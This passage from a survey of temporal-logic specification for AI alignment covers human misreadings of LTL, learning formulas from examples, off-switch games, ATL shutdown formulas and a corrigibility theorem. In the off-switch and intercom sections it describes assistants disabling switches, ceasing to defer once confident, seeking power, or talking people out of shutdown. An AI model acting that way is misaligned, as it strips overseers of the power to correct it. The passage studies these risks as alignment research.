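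About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 also misread "until", taking "p until q" to allow q never to happen, and so did two of the researchers. Anyone who reads it this way would wrongly think that ¬harm U fit holds on the silent run, where the mugs never reach the right shelf.

A third mistake concerned things that happen exactly once. Adapted to the mugs, the task is to write "the person corrects the assistant exactly once", and the typical wrong answer is

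◇(corrected ∧ ○□¬corrected)

This formula requires a last correction but doesn't limit the earlier ones. It holds on the run with corrections on days 1 and 3, because no correction follows day 3. In the follow-up, 14 people made this mistake, some of them at the symposium.

### Swapping "eventually always" and "always eventually"

One question in the follow-up asked for a formula about a green light that may be on at first but sooner or later goes off for good. A correct answer is green U □¬green. Four of the 24 students who were asked this question instead wrote □◇¬green, which only requires the light to be off again and again, so a light that blinks for ever satisfies it. This is the same confusion as writing □◇fit for ◇□fit. According to the paper, the students' formula lets green turn on and off before it finally goes off, but the formula doesn't require the light to go off for good.

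People also misread ◇□ as stricter than it is. In the first study, four answers treated ◇□red as true only if the light stays red from the first time it turns red. On that reading, an assistant that finds the right shelf by luck on day 0, leaves it, and later returns for good would violate ◇□fit. It actually satisfies the formula, which allows fit to become true and then false any finite number of times before it stays true.

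### Spotting a specification that permits failure

A household might leave the writing to an expert and only review the result. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can review specifications correctly. Its 62 participants looked at positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification that limited how the blue team could move. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that handles measured quantities and puts time limits on its operators. The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

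Each person judged 30 cases and got 45 per cent right on average (standard deviation 20 points). Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. Each case showed the specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

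People were right more than half the time when a specification guaranteed a win, but less than half the time when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer who reads □◇fit and pictures only an assistant settling on shelf 3 would make the same mistake, because the rotating assistant's run also satisfies the formula.

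Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a remedy that teachers use, making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each answered a simpler question for ten cases, whether a specification guaranteed a win. One group just answered. The other two first had to construct three winning runs that obeyed the specification if they wanted to answer "yes", or one losing run if they wanted to answer "no". For one of these two groups, a monitor also checked whether each run obeyed the specification.

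| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% |
| Examples checked by a monitor | 67% |

The differences are not statistically significant. All three groups beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but a reviewer who is wrong about a third of the time is a weak safeguard. The exercise may also have been flawed, since three winning runs are no evidence against a losing one. A person has to look for the losing run, and the first study suggests that people don't readily do this.

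### Letting a language model draft the formula

A language model can translate the English in seconds, but then somebody has to decide whether its formula is right. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, illustrate this with two candidate translations of "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". With corrections in place of red lights, they are

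corrected ∧ ◇□¬corrected

¬corrected U (corrected ∧ ○□¬corrected)

Only the second formula is correct. The first requires a correction on day 0 and allows any finite number of later ones. Someone who can't write the second formula may well be unable to tell the two apart by reading them.

Comparing the text of two formulas is also a poor test of a translation. □fit and ¬◇¬fit are true on the same runs, although they look different. Two formulas can also contain the same symbols and mean different things, as ◇□fit and □◇fit do. A program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, and Greenman and colleagues used such a check on many of the students' answers. The same check can score a language model if someone has already written a correct formula for each English sentence. A household with a new requirement has no correct formula to compare with, so it can't check the formula it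 gets, even from a translator with an excellent score.

Prasad and colleagues propose that people judge runs instead. A language model suggests several formulas, and a program adds variants that contain known misconceptions, such as a missing "always". The program then constructs a run that satisfies one candidate formula but not another. For the two formulas above, it could show a run with a single correction on day 3, which satisfies only the second, or a run with corrections on days 0 and 3, which satisfies only the first. The person says whether the run is what they meant. The program repeats this until one candidate is left, or reports a problem if none is.

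In the user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL made a median of 13 judgements to choose among 9 candidate formulas, 10 to choose among 7, and 8 to choose among 3. In principle, two judgements are enough to reduce three candidates to one, so the method collects more evidence than it strictly needs. The candidates came from people's answers in the earlier surveys, so the study tests how well people can choose from a list, but not how often a language model's list would contain the right formula.

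### Learning the formula from labelled runs

A program can also do without a first draft and search all formulas up to a certain size. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner of this kind for finite traces. In outline, it works like this:

1. The person labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The learner lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
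3. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a run on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
4. Otherwise the person labels that run. The learner discards every formula that disagrees with the label, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. When no rival is left, the learner moves on to larger formulas, up to a fixed limit. Finally it tests its hypothesis on fresh runs.

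One example is a robot that must follow each pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner found the formula after 20 labels, or after 16 when the person also gave a hint in plain English that a delivery should come after a pickup.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. When it compared all rival formulas, it identified every target, needing an average of 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten to choose from lists of up to 5.1 million formulas. In tests where an environment restricted which runs were possible, it needed an average of 2.5 labels beyond the initial sample. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16 per cent.

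A program played the person in these experiments, and it never made a mistake. The learner discards formulas permanently, so one wrong label from a real person would eliminate the intended formula, just as an accidental objection makes the assistant rule out the right shelf. The guarantee also requires the intended formula to be within the size limit. If it is too large, the learner can still return a smaller formula that agrees with every label so far.

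Yes-or-no labels can't express that one acceptable run is better than another. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, let the person compare two finite runs and answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden. Its owner most wants it to start with tulips and then visit another kind of flower, and least wants it to visit no flowers or only one kind other than tulips. Two other outcomes fall between these, and the owner can't rank them against each other. A numerical reward would have to give one of them a higher value or give both the same value.

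Their algorithm first works out an order of ranks from the comparisons. It then arranges the runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch, and merges nodes of the tree to get a small automaton that ranks every finite run. If the comparisons contain enough information, in a sense the paper defines, the result is the smallest automaton that matches the person's preferences.

The algorithm works from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't choose which runs to compare. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, though some answers follow from others. Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is also hard. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits the comparisons is NP-complete. Their proof uses the fact that finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard even for labels, a special case in which every acceptable run beats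 every unacceptable one and all other pairs are ties.

### Why finite examples can't settle the matter

Neither of these two methods can find out whether a person wants ◇□fit or □◇fit by showing them the mugs for a finite number of days, because the two formulas are equivalent on any finite run with at least one day. ◇□fit means that the mugs are right from some day through the last one, and □◇fit means that on every day, the mugs are right then or later. Both are true exactly when the mugs are right on the last day. The follow-up survey on misconceptions included this equivalence among its questions because it holds on finite traces and fails on infinite ones.

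Roy and Huang's learner would therefore normally find no run to ask about, and would drop one of the two formulas without asking the person anything. The exception is a run with no days, which their definitions allow. On that run □◇fit is true and ◇□fit is false, so the learner could ask whether an empty history is acceptable, but it would learn nothing about mugs from the answer.

Treating a finite run as the beginning of an endless one doesn't help distinguish □◇fit from ◇□fit, because any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies or violates either formula. A monitor never reaches a verdict on them for the same reason. An automaton learned from finite runs can't distinguish them either. It can supply the test on finite histories that Manna and Pnueli use, but the same test yields □◇fit if it must pass infinitely often and ◇□fit if it may fail only finitely often, and no finite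 run shows which rule the person has in mind.

An endless run that repeats can show the difference between □◇fit and ◇□fit, because a person can understand the whole run from a short description. Suppose the mugs are on the right shelf every weekday and on the wrong one every weekend, forever. This run satisfies □◇fit but not ◇□fit. If the person accepts the run, ◇□fit is too strong, and if they reject it, □◇fit is too weak.

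◇□fit holds if the mugs are right on every day of the repeating part, and □◇fit holds if they are right on at least one. These conditions are the same if the repeating part is a single day, so it needs at least two different days to distinguish the formulas. In both surveys, the questions that asked whether an infinite run satisfied a formula used runs whose last state repeats forever. Someone who confused ◇□red with □◇red would therefore have answered all such questions about either formula correctly.

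Any two LTL formulas that differ in meaning also differ on some run that ends in a repeating loop. This follows from a classical result about automata on infinite runs, and a program can construct such a run. A learner like Roy and Huang's could therefore keep its method of asking questions and replace only the parts that evaluate formulas and construct runs. The person would then have to judge patterns that never end, such as whether a wrong shelf every weekend forever is tolerable. A designer makes the same decision when choosing between the two formulas.

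## Should alignment be stated as an eventual property?

A household could state ◇□fit correctly and prove it, but still have chosen the wrong property. Some researchers want an AI system's goal to be right from some point on. Others would start with a bound on harm or a guarantee that people can always switch the system off. Critics also object to using people's preferences as the target, or to fixing any target in advance.

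### Right from some point on

Orthogonal, an organization that works on the theoretical foundations of alignment, argues that an AI's goal "should be eventually aligned". It has in mind an AI that keeps improving itself far beyond human abilities. Orthogonal objects to pointing such an AI at a concept in its own model of the world, such as "what people want", because the AI's concepts will change as it learns, so the goal may be right only up to some point. It instead wants a purely mathematical goal that a machine with unlimited computing power would act well by pursuing. Developers would then have to design a machine with limited computing power that comes close enough.

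We can write this as a formula by letting the steps of a run be increasingly capable versions of a system instead of days. Let "aligned" be true of a version that acts well when it pursues the goal. Orthogonal wants ◇□aligned and wants to avoid aligned ∧ ◇□¬aligned. For example, the goal might be "use the shelf this person would choose after a year's thought", defined as the output of an enormous simulation. A version that can't run the simulation has to guess and may choose the wrong shelf, but every version that can approximate it well enough chooses the right one.

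The best argument for this order is that mistakes matter most in the most capable versions, because nobody can correct them by then. But ◇□aligned allows any finite number of misaligned versions, and somebody may launch one of them. Orthogonal adds that developers must make sure the system they launch is already past the point where alignment begins. With that condition, the claim about the launched system and its successors is □aligned, which is a safety property. Developers can't confirm the condition by watching the system, so they need an argument about where that point is. Orthogonal expects its plan to save fewer than half of possible worlds, and perhaps fewer than a tenth.

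### Starting out uncertain

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the work on assistance games, wants machines that start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. If the learning succeeds, ◇□fit holds. His best argument, however, is that a machine that is still uncertain has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses this as an objection to its own argument, which is about agents that treat their goal as settled.

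The reasoning comes from the off-switch game, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. Suppose the assistant is considering throwing out a box of chipped mugs. This is worth 10 to the person with probability q, and −10 otherwise. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off. Acting at once is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 10q on average, because the plan goes ahead only when it is good. When q is 0.6, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

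If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 10q − 10e. Waiting is better than acting if and only if e < 1 − q, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the assistant. If the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the assistant will wait only while it is less than 95 per cent sure.

Learning what the person wants thus removes the assistant's reason to defer. That is harmless if its confidence is justified, but if its model of the person is wrong, it stops deferring just when it needs correction. *The Veto Variable* also notes, following the original work, that if the assistant can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

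Another approach is to change the learning algorithm so that interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. According to *The Veto Variable*, Orseau and Armstrong showed that this is possible for some algorithms, but the guarantee holds only in the limit. That makes it an eventual property, so it doesn't rule out early resistance to interruption.

### First, no catastrophe

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple sets out how Safeguarded AI, the approach that ARIA went on to fund, could work. He considers human values too hard to specify for now. He would instead specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. Success would give people time to work on the harder problem. One way to write such a specification is

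P(□≤T ¬catastrophe ∧ ◇≤T water) ≥ 0.98

where □≤T means "on every day up to day T" and P is the probability if the system carries out its plan. Every run settles the statement in brackets by day T.

Dalrymple's example threshold of 98 per cent is meant to discourage the system from seeking power. In an uncertain world, more power can always make success slightly more likely, so a system that maximizes the probability of success always has a reason to seek more. A system that only has to reach 98 per cent can stop there. Dalrymple also wants to judge whole histories, because a test of the final state alone would permit any means of reaching it.

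He would also penalize plans that make the world depart from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. This creates a new incentive to control people, since a system could keep the world on that course by doing so. To counter this, he proposes a model that leaves human behaviour largely open instead of assigning it precise probabilities. The system then has to plan for many ways people might behave, and leaving them alone should be the most effective way to limit the largest possible departure from that course.

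Readers of the post raised two main objections. One was a doubt that model checking could ever handle the number of states in a realistic world model. Dalrymple replied that a simplified model with finitely many states can still give valid bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the plan fails the check and never leaves the box, which he calls "a flop rather than a foom". He agreed that building the framework for such models is the hard part.

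The other objection was that some catastrophes, such as AI propaganda that drives everyone mad, seem impossible to specify without first specifying human values. Dalrymple answered that people would settle all questions about values while writing the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than themselves. The more powerful system would only have to show that its plan meets the specification, and the penalty for departures would steer it away from propaganda. The objector then asked how to define a departure without preventing the system from acting at all, since almost any action has far-reaching effects. Another reader suggested that short time limits would make influence on people's values less likely, but conceded that some influence would be inevitable.

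The 2026 programme thesis by Ammann retains the comparison with doing nothing. It describes specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims, for example an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to inaction. For the heirloom, such a limit could be

P_assistant(◇≤365 harm) ≤ P_nothing(◇≤365 harm) + 0.001

If the heirloom has a 2 per cent chance of breaking within a year without the assistant, its chance of breaking with the assistant must be at most 2.1 per cent. This is more realistic than requiring □¬harm, which nobody can guarantee when other things in the house, such as a cat, could break the heirloom.

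The deadline is essential because, if each day brings a fixed small chance of an accident, both probabilities are 1 over an unending run, and even a very clumsy assistant satisfies the inequality. The inequality also doesn't distinguish harm the assistant causes from other harm. An assistant that prevents nearly all the usual accidents by shutting the cat out can satisfy it despite having a 2 per cent chance of dropping the heirloom itself. An assistant that does nothing always satisfies it, so designers still need to require the assistant to perform a task.

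ARIA's original 2024 plan for the programme was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI has also progressed faster than ARIA expected, and ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The programme now mainly aims to verify AI outputs, such as software and controllers. This is useful, but a proof about a power-grid controller doesn't restrict the later actions of the AI that designed it.

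### The power to correct

People who do not trust a system to learn their wishes, or a model of the world to predict harm, can still ask for a lasting ability to intervene. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express this. It describes systems in which several agents make choices at each step, and the choices together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule for choosing based on what has happened so far. The formula ⟨⟨person⟩⟩φ means that the person has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ, with the empty set in the brackets, means that φ holds on all runs.

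"At every reachable point the person can bring about shutdown" is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□⟨⟨person⟩⟩◇off

while "shutdown eventually happens" is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩◇off. An assistant with a working switch that nobody ever presses satisfies the strategy formula, but "shutdown eventually happens" is false of it. The strategy formula is also stronger than AG EF off, the CTL formula for "it is always possible to switch the assistant off". If shutdown needs both the person's command and the assistant's consent, AG EF off is true, because the assistant might consent. The ATL formula is false, because the person can't make it consent.

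Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer instead of a button, and this reveals a weakness in the ATL formula. Suppose the assistant has no switch but shuts down permanently after a thousand years. Shutdown then happens whatever the person does, so every strategy they have "brings it about", and the strategy formula is true. To express control, we need a time limit:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□⟨⟨person⟩⟩○off

This requires that the person can always have the assistant off by the next day. The thousand-year timer does not meet that requirement. A short timer would still usefully supplement a switch, because it works even if the assistant has talked the person out of ever using the switch. Dalrymple adds that a timer makes power less useful to the system, since power has to produce results before the time runs out.

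A model checker can find the states where ⟨⟨person⟩⟩◇off holds by working backwards. It starts with the set of states where the assistant is off, then adds every state where the person has a choice that leads into the set whatever the assistant chooses. It repeats this step until the set stops growing, and the result is another least solution.

Suppose the person gives the shutdown command over an intercom that the assistant can unplug. Once the assistant unplugs it, nothing the person does leads to "off", so the formula with ○ is false for this household. It is false even if the assistant would never unplug the intercom, because its truth in ATL depends on everything the assistant could do. The designer can bolt the intercom to the wall, or prove that the assistant's policy never unplugs it and treat that policy as a fixed part of the system. ATL also doesn't require people to know their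 own strategies. A person who has forgotten the code for the off switch still has a strategy in the standard sense, because some code works.

### What a theorem about corrigibility assumes

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to guarantee that the assistant's policy is corrigible, meaning that it remains open to correction. Under the five criteria the paper adopts, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from asking, doesn't seek its own shutdown, creates only successors that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its task.

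In a game with one round, the assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for permission, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

| Weight | Rewards |
|---|---|
| α₁ | waiting for permission |
| α₂ | keeping the off switch usable |
| α₃ | telling the truth |
| α₄ | avoiding side effects |
| α₅ | doing the task |

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅. If the assistant waits instead of acting, the first part rises from −1 to 1, a gain of 2α₁. In exchange, it can lose at most 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for side effects and 2Bα₅ for the task, where B is the largest possible size of the task reward. Waiting is therefore always better if

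α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

With similar gaps between the other weights, an agent following any optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects. This covers all the criteria except the one about successors, which doesn't arise in a single round.

Deference here doesn't depend on uncertainty, so the assistant continues to defer when it becomes sure of itself. But the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, since an agent that gets most of its reward for waiting will wait. The hard part is giving a real system these rewards, which it has to learn from data. Nayebi proves that small errors lead to a small chance of misbehaviour. For example, with weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, a side-effect penalty of either 0 or 1, and a combined error of 0.01, the chance of misbehaviour is at most about 2.3 per cent. The abstract calls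 these mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history, which a low average doesn't guarantee.

The assistant might break a rule in one round to get more reward in later ones. The multi-round theorem therefore requires each safety margin to exceed an allowance for everything later rounds could change. According to Nayebi's appendix, in the most favourable case, large enough weights can meet this requirement if the discount factor γ is below one third. Otherwise, developers have to limit the size of rewards.

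The requirement seems to be stricter than that. The four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the allowance is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), while the margin for side effects is at most α₄. The margin can exceed the allowance only if γ is below one ninth, which means a reward tomorrow must count for less than a ninth of the same reward today. Scaling all the rewards down doesn't help, because the margin and the allowance shrink by the same factor.

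The guarantee also weakens quickly as rounds are added. With γ = 0.1, the theorem multiplies the error by 1,111,111 to cover seven rounds. It covers only a fixed number of rounds and assumes that successors inherit the same five rewards. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker may have altered, whether that agent will ever break the rules.

Corrigibility doesn't imply that the assistant does good. Suppose an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible assistant asks permission, receives it and does harm. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi must assume a vigilant overseer, who switches the assistant off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. The overseer's power in this one-round game also depends on the assistant, because the overseer can reply only if the assistant waits.

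### Norms instead of preferences

The formulas about "fit" assume that there is a shelf the person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people construct them from their reasons and values, often differently in different situations. Preferences can change without becoming better informed, and people sometimes can't compare two options. If shelf 1 is near the sink and shelf 3 is out of a toddler's reach, the person may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good, and then "fit" has no clear meaning.

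Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good general assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It helps people make hard choices without deciding for them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. One such standard might be □(hard → ¬decide), meaning that the assistant never makes a hard choice for the person. This standard applies from the start, whereas ◇□fit allows a long delay.

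Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still recommend temporal logics for commitments over time, such as keeping a promise. They also say that an assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but treat this as separate from learning how to help. A designer could therefore require ◇□fit for questions on which the person has a stable preference, and role-specific standards throughout.

The main difficulty is agreeing on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no definitive list and leave the decision to society. Dalrymple suggests a bargain between everyone affected, in which a randomly chosen person dictates the outcome if the talks fail. A reader of his post objected that a few fanatics who wanted to torture everyone else could dominate such a bargain, because the others would concede a great deal to avoid any chance of a fanatic being chosen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems with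 different standards to a single system for all of humanity. That lowers the stakes of each agreement, but people still have to agree on standards for each system.

### Writing obligations

An ordinary temporal formula can forbid something, but once a run violates □¬harm, the formula gives no guidance about what to do next. Deontic logic adds an operator O for obligation. On a common reading, O p is true when p holds on all the best runs that are still possible. O□¬harm can then be true on day 0 even if the assistant breaks the heirloom on day 6. A further rule can cover that case:

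□(harm → O◇≤1 told)

After any breakage, the assistant ought to tell the person by the next day.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine obligations with probabilities. Their formulas can state that an agent ought to see to it that it has at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal without falling into a pit. They keep obligations separate from the agent's task. A home-care robot might get a reward for finishing its work quickly, subject to rules such as giving medication after breakfast except on fasting days. It would be hard to design a single reward that balances speed and all the rules correctly.

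Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. In each state, it discards actions that would make the required outcome too unlikely, then chooses the most rewarding action left. It provably ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change of action in a single state can improve. In tests on two models with four and six states, it sometimes stopped at a suboptimal policy. Making some choices at random helped, but when the robot had to reach a goal without meeting a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

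The theorem's proof seems to miss a case. When the algorithm tests a new action, it assumes the robot will follow its old policy afterwards. Suppose the old policy is to deliver the medicine from the kitchen. The robot could instead fetch the newspaper from the hall, which earns a reward, and then return to the kitchen. Fetching the newspaper passes the test because the old policy would deliver the medicine as soon as the robot got back. But under the new policy, the robot fetches the newspaper whenever it is in the kitchen, so it never delivers the medicine. This is the same mistake as leaving the button for a later agent to press. The algorithm could avoid it by checking the whole new policy before accepting a change.

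Deontic logic plays little part in the algorithm. Makarova and Abbas define an obligation as what holds when the agent acts optimally for some underlying measure of value, but they don't have that measure. The algorithm treats the temporal formula inside the obligation as a constraint. It shows how to act on a norm that somebody has already written, but not what to do after violating one.

### Specifications that stay open

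Norms can also go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed specification is enough for a highly autonomous system, for three reasons. Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose. People's values conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. And a capable system changes the world its specification was written for.

One of Spizzirri's examples is consent. An assistant must get the user's consent before it does anything important, and at first this means explicit approval. Over time, the user comes to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Explicit approval is then no longer the same as free consent, and the original rule doesn't determine which one it requires. In a formula such as □(important → consent), the meaning of "consent" has become unclear, even though □ ("always") means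 what it did before.

The argument applies directly to Orthogonal's goal, which is supposed to stay the same through every later version of the AI. Spizzirri also applies it to Russell's uncertain machines, which are uncertain about a person's utility function but assume that one exists. Spizzirri thinks regular retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. The concepts in an open specification would instead keep changing as the system interacts with people. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, so the argument doesn't rule out bounded tasks with a shutdown timer.

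As formal support, Spizzirri cites the theorem by Alur and colleagues on the limits of learning from samples. But the formula in that theorem has a fixed meaning, so the theorem is not evidence about concepts whose meaning changes.

A fixed formula can also require openness. For example, □(outdated → ◇revised) requires that whenever a rule becomes outdated, somebody eventually revises it. Like other response formulas, it sets no limit on the delay. It also allows a revision that suits the system better than the people it serves. Spizzirri acknowledges that an open system's values might drift away from human values, or that someone might manipulate them, and that such a system is at least as hard to verify as a closed one. The argument for accepting these risks is that people can watch the system develop and intervene, as they do with children. This works only if people keep the power to intervene,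 so at least that requirement has to stay fixed while the system revises the others. Spizzirri also points out, without offering a solution, that the rules for monitoring an open system are themselves a specification and could become closed too.
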